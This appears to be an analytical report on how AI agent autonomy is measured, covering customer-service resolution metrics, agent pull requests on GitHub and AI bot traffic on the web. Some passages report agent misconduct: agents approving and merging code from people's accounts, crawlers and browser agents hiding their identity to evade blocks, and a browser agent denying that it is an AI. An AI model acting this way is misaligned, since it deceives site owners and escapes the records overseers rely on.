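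These Anthropic employees were in the loop in that work stopped until they answered, but they could not have read all the output. Transcripts record users' answers and instructions but not what they read, so usage data will tend to show that users responded but not that they left output unread. Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users, but the same limitation applies to any chat log.

A directive share is therefore more safely read as the share of conversations that needed little or no follow-up than as the share of work that nobody supervised. Companies could learn more about supervision by asking a random sample of users, shortly after a directive conversation, whether they had checked the result and what they did with it. A few thousand answers would show how often people accept delegated work unchecked, which classifying more transcripts would not show.

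## Customer-service agents: containment and resolution rates

Customer-service software records whether an employee took over from the AI, which a chat transcript rarely shows. Companies that sell customer-service agents base their main statistics on these records. The simplest is the containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a human employee. It doesn't measure whether those customers got help.

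### One thousand contacts

Suppose an online shop puts an agent on its website, and 1,000 customers contact it in a month. The agent passes 300 to staff. Another 200 leave before they get an answer, 400 get an answer and say nothing more, and 100 tell the agent it has solved their problem. Within a week, 80 of the 400 silent customers come back with the same problem.

| Measure | Formula | Shop |
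|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | contacts passed to staff ÷ all contacts | 30% |
| Containment rate | contacts never passed to staff ÷ all contacts | 70% |
| Deflection rate | contacts the agent completed that staff would otherwise have handled ÷ all contacts | 50% at most |
| Resolution rate | contacts counted as solved ÷ all contacts | 50% if silence counts as success, 10% if not |
| Repeat-contact rate | solved contacts whose customer returns with the same problem ÷ contacts counted as solved | 16% (80 of 500) |

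Counting the 80 returning customers as unresolved lowers the higher resolution rate to 42%. The other 320 silent customers may have got what they needed, given up or bought from another shop.

Repeat contacts can also push containment up. If the software logs the 80 returns as new contacts, and those customers get the same useless answer and leave, containment rises to 780 out of 1,080, or 72%. If staff handle all 80 instead, it falls to 65%. Counting customers instead of contacts would avoid the first result, because a customer who came back and left again would count only once.

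Deflection is the hardest of the five to measure, and vendors disagree about what it means. Microsoft defines it as the percentage of requests that self-service completes and live representatives would otherwise handle, so a company has to estimate what customers would have done without the agent. If 100 of the shop's 500 answered customers would have found the help page themselves, deflection is 40%. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts every conversation that doesn't end in escalation, even one that ends with the agent's default reply. The shop's deflection rate under that rule equals its containment rate, 70%.

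*Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a Salesforce training course on Agentforce, defines deflection in two ways. The headline rate covers every session that ends without escalation, but the chart of outcomes counts a session as deflected only if the user ended it, and treats sessions that time out as abandoned. The course's example, a fictional resort, has a deflection rate of 38%, an escalation rate of 42% and an abandonment rate of 27%. These figures fit neither definition, because deflection and escalation add up to 80% when the first requires 100%, and all three rates add up to 107% when the second allows at most 100%. Salesforce also counts transfers to "another agent" as escalations, so some escalations may not involve a person.

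### What vendors count as resolved

Intercom, whose agent is called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the first kind "confirmed" and the second "assumed", though in April 2025 it called them "hard" and "soft" resolutions. A reply to a greeting doesn't count, and neither does silence after Fin has asked a clarifying question. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution. The shop's 80 returning customers would therefore count as failures if they reopened the old chat, but perhaps not if they started a new one.

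Some conversations count as resolved even though a customer asked for a person or an employee stepped in. Businesses can have Intercom's Fin collect information from a customer who asks for staff before it hands them over. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom still records a resolution. In early 2025, a Fin customer posting as bosbeest objected that his team sometimes corrected a wrong answer before the customer could ask for help, and Intercom still credited Fin with a resolution. Intercom replied in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that it had wrongly described the rule at an event that May, and that a reply from staff does not cancel a resolution. The resolution rate therefore includes conversations in which a human corrected the agent's work.

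Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67% in 2026, across more than 7,000 teams. That rate includes resolutions assumed because the customer didn't reply. In the forum where bosbeest complained, another user reported that confirmed resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30% after a change of settings. If those were shares of all conversations, and if that team were typical, more than half of the 67% would be assumed. One anecdote can't establish that, but Intercom could settle the question by publishing the confirmed and assumed rates separately. According to Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, Fin counts only resolutions where the issue "was confirmed solved", which contradicts Intercom's help page.

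If a customer has not followed up within 72 hours, Zendesk has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent met the request. Conversations that pass are "verified" resolutions and those that fail are "contained" ones. Until May 2026, only verified resolutions counted towards the automated resolution rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) introduced a formula that also counts contained ones, and warned customers that their rates might rise. If the model passes 300 of the shop's 500 answered contacts, the rate goes from 30% to 50% even though the agent has not changed. Zendesk has recalculated up to two years of past data, so its dashboards should show no jump, but rates published before the change are not comparable with those published after it.

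The model's check is better than relying on silence alone, but it covers only the text. An agent that clearly and politely promises a refund will probably pass whether or not the money arrives. Customers may also discover that a refund hasn't arrived after the check has run. If the shop's 80 returns are spread evenly over the week, about 46 come after the 72 hours are up.

Zendesk's earlier rule was looser. In *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, staff explained that a ticket counted as resolved if the customer had opened a suggested article and nobody had replied for 72 hours. They correctly argued that customers often don't click "yes" when their problem is solved, but promised a review after complaints. One business said in a Zendesk forum that customers had written back, "I never solved the ticket!"

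Salesforce uses "resolution" most loosely on its own help site, where it means any interaction that ends without a handoff to a human. It counts customer-confirmed resolutions separately, as does Workato, an automation company, in *AgentX Support*, the guide to its support agent. Decagon, a start-up that sells customer-service agents, also defines resolution as the absence of escalation, according to Jiang's *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* (2024).

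| Definition | What counts | Shop's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, for Decagon | no escalation | 70% |
| Salesforce, help site | no handoff after the customer has asked something | 50% to 70% |
| Intercom | an answer and no further request | 50% |
| Zendesk, since May 2026 | an answer and no follow-up in 72 hours | 50% |
| Zendesk, before May 2026 | the same, and a model judges the request met | 30%, if the model passes 300 |
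| Workato, confirmed resolutions | the customer marks the conversation as helpful | 10% |

The range for Salesforce depends on whether the 200 customers who left early had typed a question first.

### Charging per resolution

Several vendors charge for each resolution, so the definition also determines the bill. At Intercom's price of $0.99, the shop would pay $495 for its 500 resolutions, or $99 if only the confirmed ones counted. Intercom therefore has a financial reason to count unconfirmed resolutions. But many satisfied customers close the chat without confirming that it helped, so a vendor paid only for confirmed resolutions would not be paid for much of its work.

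Prices are hard to compare for the same reason. Fin's marketing gives Zendesk's price as $1.50 per resolution for customers who commit to a volume. At that price, the shop would pay Zendesk less than Intercom only if Zendesk's model classified fewer than 330 of the 500 contacts as resolved.

Sierra, another company that sells customer-service agents, argues in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that charging by outcome aligns its interests with its clients'. It agrees with each client in advance what counts as an outcome, and in most cases charges nothing for an unresolved or escalated conversation. Jiang, Decagon's director of product, favors charging by the conversation. She questions whether a frustrated customer who stops responding has had the problem resolved, and argues that vendors paid by the conversation have no incentive to push partial resolutions or avoid difficult cases.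 She says most of Decagon's customers choose to pay by the conversation.

Both companies are defending how they make their money. Jiang is right that a per-resolution fee rewards a vendor for keeping customers away from staff. But with a per-conversation fee, the vendor earns as much from a useless answer as from a good one, and earns again when the customer comes back. The shop's 80 returning customers would add 80 fees. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* favours paying for verified resolutions because it ties the vendor's income to the client's results. That seems the best of these options as long as the client can audit the verification. The client is well placed to do so because it can see who later phoned or emailed about the same problem.

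Intercom has removed part of the incentive to keep customers from reaching staff. It now charges the same $0.99 for a handoff as for a resolution when Fin follows a procedure that the business designed to end in a handoff. It charges nothing when the customer asks for a person. The resolution rate excludes planned handoffs, so counting every outcome that Intercom bills for would overstate how often Fin finished alone.

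### Klarna's assistant since 2024

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has the best-known deployment. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to OpenAI, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, with customer satisfaction on a par with human agents and 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

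The two-thirds figure may not be a containment rate, because it is unclear whether it includes chats that the assistant began and an employee finished. The figure of 700 is also difficult to reconstruct. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, 700 of them would have had just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, but Klarna said that customers used to need 11 minutes to settle an errand. Employees may have handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes may have included waiting, or the assistant may have taken mostly quick questions.

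The drop in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these claims, because it gives some evidence of whether silent customers had been helped. But a 25% drop could be a fall from 16% to 12% or from 40% to 30%, which would describe very different services.

According to Klarna's IPO filing, customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. As Fintech Takes points out, the larger fall came before the assistant launched, though the two falls were about equal in percentage terms, at 16% and 15%. The $37 million saved in 2024 is close to the $40 million that Klarna had predicted from the assistant, but it is also about what the existing trend would have produced.

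In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company's push for automation had lowered the quality of service. Many reports treated this as a retreat from AI. The new hiring of human agents began as a pilot with two remote workers, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian summary of the interview. Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna now wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human, and that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. That share was the same as in the launch month, even though the company had since concluded that quality had suffered, so it is a poor guide to whether customers are getting good help.

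On Klarna's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*. Customer growth would raise this number, which rose 22%, even if the assistant's share of contacts stayed flat. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that its total headcount had fallen 49% in three years, but that figure covers every department, so it isn't a good measure of customer-service work. Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. As of July 2026, Klarna had resumed recruiting support staff for more complex cases, according to IBTimes UK's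 *AI Layoffs Backfire*. The company seems to have added some people for hard cases while the assistant continued to do most of the work.

IBTimes UK also reports that the chatbot at Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, can handle about 47% of customer enquiries, and that Ingka retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers. Klarna's higher figure of two-thirds doesn't show that its assistant is more autonomous, because the two companies receive different kinds of questions, such as those about late payments or furniture, and neither has defined "handle".

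### Acting, routing and reaching a person

A high containment rate shows that employees rarely stepped in, which is one part of autonomy, but not how much the agent was able to do. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes an agent that checks the company's policies, carries out the necessary actions and confirms the result with the customer, but the outcome can also be purely informational. For example, Intercom's agent, Fin, is credited with a resolution for recommending running shoes under $100. An agent that can only quote a shop's help pages might resolve 50% of contacts by explaining how to request a refund. An agent that issues refunds itself might also resolve 50%, while making decisions that cost the shop money.

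Salesforce's engagement rate comes closer to measuring this, because it counts only sessions in which the user received a reply tied to an action by the agent. But an action could be anything from looking up an order to cancelling it, and a business interested in autonomy would need to separate the two.

The rates also depend on which contacts the business sends to the agent. If the shop receives 5,000 contacts a month by phone, email and chat, and sends the agent only the 1,000 simplest, its 70% containment rate amounts to 14% of all contacts. If the shop then added harder questions, containment would probably fall even though the agent was doing more work alone. Intercom reports that Fin's average rate kept rising while Fin took on more complex queries, which would indicate real improvement if the average covered the same teams throughout.

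Some customers ask for a human straight away, and Salesforce recently began to count them separately from those the agent fails to help. If 100 of the shop's 300 escalations were immediate requests for a human, the agent handed 200 of the 900 customers who tried it to a human, or 22%.

A business can raise its containment rate by hiding the button customers use to ask for a person. This would also raise Zendesk's deflection rate, which counts any conversation that doesn't reach a human, even if the customer asked for one and the transfer failed. Zendesk's stricter measure, "AI agent-handled", excludes conversations with any attempt at escalation and requires that the AI agent understood the customer's last message.

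## Agent contributions in public code repositories

Only a vendor and its clients can check a resolution rate, because customers' conversations are private. But many programmers use agents on public code. GitHub, the largest code host, shows who changed what in every public project, so researchers can count agents' contributions without help from the companies that make the agents.

Suppose the shop's website were a public project on GitHub. The agent that fixed the duplicate emails would save its changes as a commit, with an author, a date and a message. It would put the commit on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and open a pull request. People or review software could then comment, approve or ask for changes. Someone with permission would merge the branch into the main code or close the pull request without merging it. GitHub records which account took each step and when, but not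 what happened on the developer's computer beforehand.

### Signs that an agent did the work

| Sign | Example | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Copilot and Devin open pull requests from accounts of their own | agents that use the developer's account, such as Codex and Claude Code | older bots that only update software packages, unless researchers remove them |
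| Branch name | Codex's branches start with "codex/" | branches with a changed prefix | changes that a person added to the agent's branch |
| Co-author line | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in a commit message | tools that don't sign, and developers who switch signing off | commits that a person mostly wrote |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code | files that developers keep out of the repository | projects that set up an agent and hardly used it |
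| Style | emojis and unusually thorough descriptions | agents that write plainly | people who write this way |

A tool's default settings affect how much of its work researchers can see. Claude Code signs its commits unless the developer turns this off, and some projects instruct their agents never to sign. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use have none in their commits. About 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the repository, though researchers can spot these projects if the agent files appear in the public list of excluded files.

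An agent's default settings can also create contributions. Replit's agent saves a commit at every prompt, while Codex's cloud service opens a pull request for its work, so Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents' public output, warns against ranking agents by its totals. Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025. In the last full week of October 2026, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counted about 1.6 million pull requests marked as Claude Code's and about 13,000 from Copilot's agent. Some of the growth in Claude Code's pull requests must come from the change in its workflow. Counting only bot accounts would miss almost all of this growth, a limitation that Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* acknowledges in its own figures.

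Counting undisclosed agent work as human can reverse a finding. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests that change the files used to set up servers and networks. It attributed 38,621 of them to agents, but only 10,779 disclosed this. Projects merged 76.3% of the disclosed agent pull requests, 87.4% of the undisclosed ones and 78.9% of those by humans. A researcher who relied on disclosure would have counted the undisclosed ones as human and concluded that projects merged agents' pull requests less often than people's, at 76% against 80%. Counting all 38,621 as agents' work shows that projects merged them more often than people's, at 84% against 79%.

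### AIDev and merge rates

AIDev is the best-known collection of agent pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for signs of five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Their 2025 paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, counts 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025, 90% of them from Codex. Their 2026 paper, *AIDev*, counts 932,791 from 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. The collection also includes reviews, comments and code changes for 33,596 of these, all from projects that more than 100 users had starred (bookmarked).

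In the first release, Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones from the same projects, all of which had at least 500 stars. The last column of the table excludes pull requests that were still open.

| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Median time to merge | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 hours | 83% |
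| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 hours | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 hours | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 hours | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 hours | 50% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 hours | 54% |

Humans rank above every agent either way, but the order of the agents changes. The rates for Claude Code and Cursor are also rough, because they contributed only 101 and 144 pull requests, respectively.

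Copilot's merge rate depends heavily on which pull requests are counted. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68.0%, counting only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. PRarena, a website that tracks merge rates, gave 63.2% in October 2025, or 93.1% without drafts. Copilot opens a pull request early and revises it in public, while Codex users tend to iterate in private and open one when they like the result. Counting drafts therefore lowers Copilot's rate relative to Codex's by including the kind of failures that Codex users never publish, but excluding them inflates Copilot's rate because abandoned attempts often stay drafts.

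This also makes Codex's median of 18 minutes hard to interpret. Li and colleagues worry that such quick merges indicate shallow review, but a developer may have spent an hour checking the change before she opened the pull request, and the recorded time would not include that hour.

Newer figures favour agents. GitHub reports that in September 2026 projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected agent, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. In February, agents were behind, at 83%. The agents may have improved, but they may also be working more in projects that merge nearly everything, such as a developer's own. In the infrastructure study, undisclosed agents had a merge rate 8.5 points higher than humans overall, but 4.0 points lower within the same project after adjusting for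 the size of the change, the tool and the month. Disclosed agents trailed by 10.4 points. Agents' overall merge rate can therefore rise without any project becoming more willing to accept their work.

### How many projects use agents

In mid-October 2025, about 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed signs of agents. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) raised the estimate to between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects by 21 February 2026. In April, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found signs of agents in 26% to 33% of nearly the same set, and in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025. The newer projects are the subject of *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

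The high end of each range corrects for hidden use. Of the new projects, 7,680 had agent files or had listed them for exclusion, and 73% of these also had visible agent commits. Another 1,510 had visible agent commits but no files. If agent commits are also visible in 73% of the projects that used agents but had no files, there were about 2,060 such projects. That brings the total to about 9,740, or 76% of new projects. But developers who keep agent files out of the repository may also be more likely to switch off signing, and then even the high estimate would be too low.

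Commit sizes also suggest hidden agent use. The median commit classified as human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly write three times as much, and suspect that some of these commits contain unsigned agent work. But new projects may also start with larger additions, so the gap doesn't show how much agent work is unsigned.

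The 72% probably overstates agent use in new projects generally. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and agents help a young project reach both quickly. Many of the projects are also tools for AI agents, and their developers are likely to use agents themselves.

The share of work that agents do is a separate question from how many projects have tried them:

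| What the researchers counted | Period | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests on GitHub that began as an agent's draft (GitHub) | September 2026 | over 40% |
| The 1,990 most recent public pull requests (Amplifying) | 1 December 2026 | 17.8% |
| Commits in 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages (*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026)) | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Commits in 15 large projects (RedMonk, an analyst firm) | first half of 2026 | under 1% |

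GitHub's figure was 17% in March. It excludes bots that GitHub can identify, which raises agents' share of the rest, and it appears to include private repositories. GitHub may also recognise agents that leave no public sign. GitHub's figures imply up to 275 million pull requests in September, or about 6,400 a minute. If only a tenth were public, Amplifying's sample of 1,990 would cover about three minutes, so its result could depend on where people were awake at the time.

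The two commit counts are low partly because they include only commits that explicitly disclose agent use, and partly because established projects seem to use agents less. Even in widely used packages, though, the share has risen steeply from 0.48% in August 2025.

### What full logs add

A pull request shows the result of an agent's work but not the steps that led to it, and an attempt that never led to a pull request leaves no such record. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides this missing information for agents that run on GitHub's own servers. GitHub displays the full log of each task these agents attempt on public projects. The researchers searched for every such task in about two million repositories with at least 10 stars and downloaded the logs. Developers did not have to opt in. The dataset also includes failed attempts, while SWE-chat keeps only sessions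 that led to a commit.

The data cover 363,624 tasks in 40,565 repositories from May 2025 to 29 September 2026. Each task contains one or more "sessions", 635,886 in all. A session here is one run of the agent after a request, which is closer to a turn as defined earlier. The logs include the request, the model's reasoning text and 28.5 million tool calls with their results, an average of 45.6 calls per run. That is more than four times Anthropic's average of about 10 actions per prompt in Claude Code, probably because people give cloud agents whole jobs, while they give Claude Code both jobs and many quick questions.

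In the logs, about 44% of runs began with a comment, a review or a request for fixes on an existing pull request, so much of the agent's work consists of responding to feedback. Another 18% began when someone assigned the agent an issue, a written description of a bug or task. Failed automated checks and security or quality alerts triggered about 2% of runs, and outside software or GitHub's programming interface triggered about 11%. Assuming that people wrote the comments and assigned the issues, at most about 13% of runs, those in these last two groups, started without a person.

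Nearly all the runs in AgentLogs (98.8%) used Copilot, so the dataset provides little evidence about other agents. Runs fell from about 3,000 a day in early April to about 840 in September, while agents' share of all GitHub pull requests more than doubled. Developers may have switched to other agents, or the growth may have been in private projects. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, GitHub seems to have recorded requests for code review as agent runs, which added about 35,000 runs and created a spike that does not reflect a change in use.

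### Who opened, reviewed and merged

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 AIDev pull requests from start to finish. Agents started at least 96% of those from Copilot, Devin and Cursor, while humans started at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code. They conclude that Codex and Claude Code leave the direction of work mainly to people. But they determined who started each pull request by the name on the first commit. If Codex does all the work and commits it under the developer's name, the pull request counts as human-started. A pull request from Copilot can count as agent-started even if a person wrote the issue that led to it. The difference between the two groups may therefore be mostly a difference in whose name each tool commits under.

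Reviews are harder to miss because they are separate events. In the first AIDev release, 58.2% of agent pull requests received no recorded review, 21.8% received reviews from humans only, and about 20% received at least one from a bot, with or without a human. Among human pull requests, 75.3% received no recorded review and 10% received one from a bot. Nine of the ten busiest review bots used AI. The review bot often came from the same vendor as the agent. For example, Copilot's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. By 2026, automated review had overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents, according to research by He and colleagues cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

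Agent pull requests usually have only one human reviewer. Raida and Hou found that a single developer handled 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests, as reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 39.7% of agent pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. The single developer is probably often the person who launched the agent.

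*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones, and warns that this may limit independent oversight. But the two figures don't imply the same lack of review, because a person who merges code that Codex wrote under her name may have checked the agent's work, while a person who merges her own code may be the only one who has seen it.

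Agents seem to merge very little on their own authority. Chung and Hassan found 54 pull requests that an automated account merged, and a human had reviewed 33 of them first. They treat the other 21, or 0.07% of the total, as an upper bound on autonomous merging, since a person may have set up automatic merging in advance. But some agents merge through human accounts, so the true number could be higher. *Who Approved This?* (2026) searched transcripts at a financial technology start-up and found agents issuing approval and merge commands from people's accounts. In a hand check of 30 matches, an agent had performed the approval or merge in every case, though one match pointed to the wrong command. GitHub's records would attribute all of these to people. The transcripts don't show whether a person had told the agent to issue the command.

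### What a merge leaves out

A merged pull request shows that an account with permission accepted the change, but not how closely anyone supervised the agent. The record would be the same whether the shop's developer approved each of the agent's six actions and read every line before merging the fix, or turned on auto-approve and merged it unread. Chung and Hassan similarly point out that a 30-second approval and a careful reading look identical in the data. The project's rules also affect what a merge shows, because some projects require a review before merging and others let the author merge at once.

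A high merge rate, like a low intervention rate, can reflect either good work or careless checking. Raida and Hou found almost equal merge rates for pull requests handled by one person (81.2%) and by several (80.3%), but could not tell from the data whether the merged code later needed fixing. Some configuration files list which actions an agent may take without asking, which gives some evidence about supervision, but developers can change these permissions on their own machines.

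### Whose work gets counted

Public projects differ from the private code that most companies write, and heavy users dominate the totals. In Raida and Hou's data, projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests in three months, but the median project had one or two. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had written without agents in three years. In the survey of new projects, one person had 110 repositories with signs of agents, twice as many as Microsoft.

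Data collection can also remove the pull requests that people supervised most. Chung and Hassan had to exclude 42% of Copilot's pull requests because the records didn't show how they ended. In almost two-thirds of those cases, the download stopped at 30 events, so the excluded pull requests had longer histories and probably more back-and-forth with reviewers. Their results for Copilot therefore overrepresent pull requests that needed little discussion.

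## Agent traffic on the web

GitHub ties each change to an account, but most websites only log requests, and visitors can give a false name. The companies that carry and protect web traffic still publish estimates of how much of it comes from AI. Most of the traffic they count involves no delegation, though news reports often present the estimates as evidence that agents are taking over the web.

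### Four kinds of automated visit

*Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026), a report by Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, sorts AI bots into four types. All four might visit a shop where Marta, the bakery owner, could buy the new dough mixer she wants.

| Type | What happens at the shop | Did a user's request cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | a bot copies the shop's pages in bulk to build a language model | no |
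| Search crawler | a bot copies pages into an index for an AI search product | no |
| Fetcher | Marta asks a chatbot which mixers cost under $400, and it loads the shop's price page | yes |
| Agent | Marta asks an agent to order a mixer, and it clicks through the shop, fills in her address and pays | yes |

A fetch shows that a person left some reading to the AI. Only an agent's visit shows the AI acting on the site.

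User-triggered visits also differ in their timing. When Cloudflare, another network operator, split AI crawling by purpose in July 2025, user-triggered visits rose and fell in a daily cycle, while training crawls, nearly 80% of the total, were erratic. A regular cycle alone doesn't prove that a user asked for something, though. Akamai found that bots of all kinds on commerce sites slow down at weekends and slowed most on Christmas Day, presumably because the people who run them take time off.

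### How a site identifies its visitors

Each request includes a **user-agent string**, a line of text that names the software. OpenAI, for example, uses "GPTBot" for training crawls and "ChatGPT-User" for fetches. Anyone can copy these names. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that a significant portion of requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from outside those companies' infrastructure.

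Some bots don't declare themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, notes that Perplexity publishes names for its bots, but Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic names to evade blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works like a human assistant, so it doesn't have to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site lists where bots may go.

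An AI company can publish the IP address ranges its bots use, so that a site can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. This works for bots that run on the company's servers, but not for an agent in a user's browser, whose requests come from the user's own internet connection.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses cryptographic signatures to identify a bot's operator. The bot signs its requests with the operator's private key, and the site checks the signature with a public key the operator has published. An impostor can copy a bot's name but can't produce its signature. However, a valid signature doesn't show whether a user asked for the visit, and a bot posing as a person can leave its requests unsigned. Akamai and Visa have partnered on a related identity check for agents that pay at online shops.

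**Behavioural detection** does not need the agent's cooperation. Akamai often catches scripts that imitate a browser because they omit details a real browser sends or get the version format wrong. An agent that drives a real browser gets these details right, so detectors have to look at how it clicks and types. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, tested browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity in February 2026. Perplexity's agent triggered "paste" events when it filled in a form, whereas a person typing normally produces a series of keystrokes. Claude's agent correctly reported what it was 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using a language model once. A guest author in Akamai's report claims that shopping agents imitate human behaviour "perfectly", but these products did not. *FP-Agent* (2026) develops the same general approach,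 fingerprinting, for seven browsing agents.

Agents in a user's own browser are the hardest to spot. An AI browser such as Comet runs on the user's computer, with the user's IP address and logged-in accounts. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that AI browsers like Comet appear in site logs as Chrome, load ads and solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. A single visit can also include actions by both the user and the agent. For example, a user might search for a mixer, let the agent fill in the delivery form, and then click "buy".

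These products also seem to make up most agent traffic. In April 2026, HUMAN Security attributed 48% of the agent traffic it observed to Comet, 21% to OpenAI's Atlas browser and 17% to Claude's Chrome extension, or about 87% in total. The true share could be higher, since a detector is more likely to miss an agent in a user's browser than one that runs on a company's servers.

### What the operators report

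The newest estimates cover very different things. Cloudflare's come from its public dashboard, Radar, as reported by PPC Land and by TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Imperva, part of the technology group Thales, publishes its own in the *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). The Manila Times reports the figure from Fastly, another network operator, in *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026), and Digiday reports TollBit's. Akamai (2025) gives AI bots' share of all bots.

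| Company | What it sells | Estimate | Denominator | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, via PPC Land | website delivery, bot controls | bots: 57.4% | requests for HTML pages | week to 5 June 2026 |
| Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | the same | bots: 35.5% | all web traffic | third quarter of 2026 |
| Imperva | bot protection | bots: over 53% | all web traffic | 2025 |
| Fastly, via The Manila Times | website delivery, security | bots: 29% | web traffic | third quarter of 2025 |
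| Akamai | website delivery, bot defences | AI bots: nearly 1% | all bot traffic on its network | report of November 2025 |
| Akamai | the same | agents: under 0.5% | AI-bot activity on commerce sites | July to December 2025 |
| HUMAN Security | bot and fraud detection | agents: 1.7% | AI-driven traffic | December 2025 |
| TollBit, via Digiday | paid access for AI bots to publishers' pages | 1 AI-bot visit per 31 human visits | human visits to publishers in its network | fourth quarter of 2025 |

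All these companies benefit if website owners worry about bots, which is a reason to be cautious about their headlines. But the wide range in their numbers comes more from their different denominators than from this shared incentive.

Cloudflare's two figures, taken from the same network a few weeks apart, show most clearly that bots' share of traffic depends on which requests are counted. A person's browser loads a page's HTML and then its images, scripts and fonts, while many bots take only the HTML. The two figures are consistent if a human page view generates about 2.5 times as many requests as a bot's. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots had passed half of traffic, although Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that this would not happen until the end of 2027. But bots were already past half of HTML requests in 2025, when people made only 43.5% of them, according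 to PPC Land's report of Cloudflare's data. Bots are still well short of half of all traffic.

Companies also sort bots differently. Cloudflare does not count Googlebot as an AI bot, because Googlebot gathers pages for both ordinary search and AI training. AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025 and Googlebot made 4.5%, so counting Googlebot would have doubled the AI share. HUMAN Security has no separate class for search crawlers, and its figures add up only if it counts them as training crawlers.

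The companies that measure this traffic also have different customers. User-triggered fetches made up about 32% of the AI traffic that HUMAN Security saw in 2025 and 15% of AI-bot activity on Akamai's commerce sites in the second half of that year. On Cloudflare, they made up 3.7% of requests from verified AI crawlers in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). HUMAN Security's AI traffic goes almost entirely to shops, media and travel companies, where chatbots need current prices and news. Cloudflare's share was 1.8% a year earlier, so the gap would probably be wider if the figures covered the same period.

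### Shares that changed denominator

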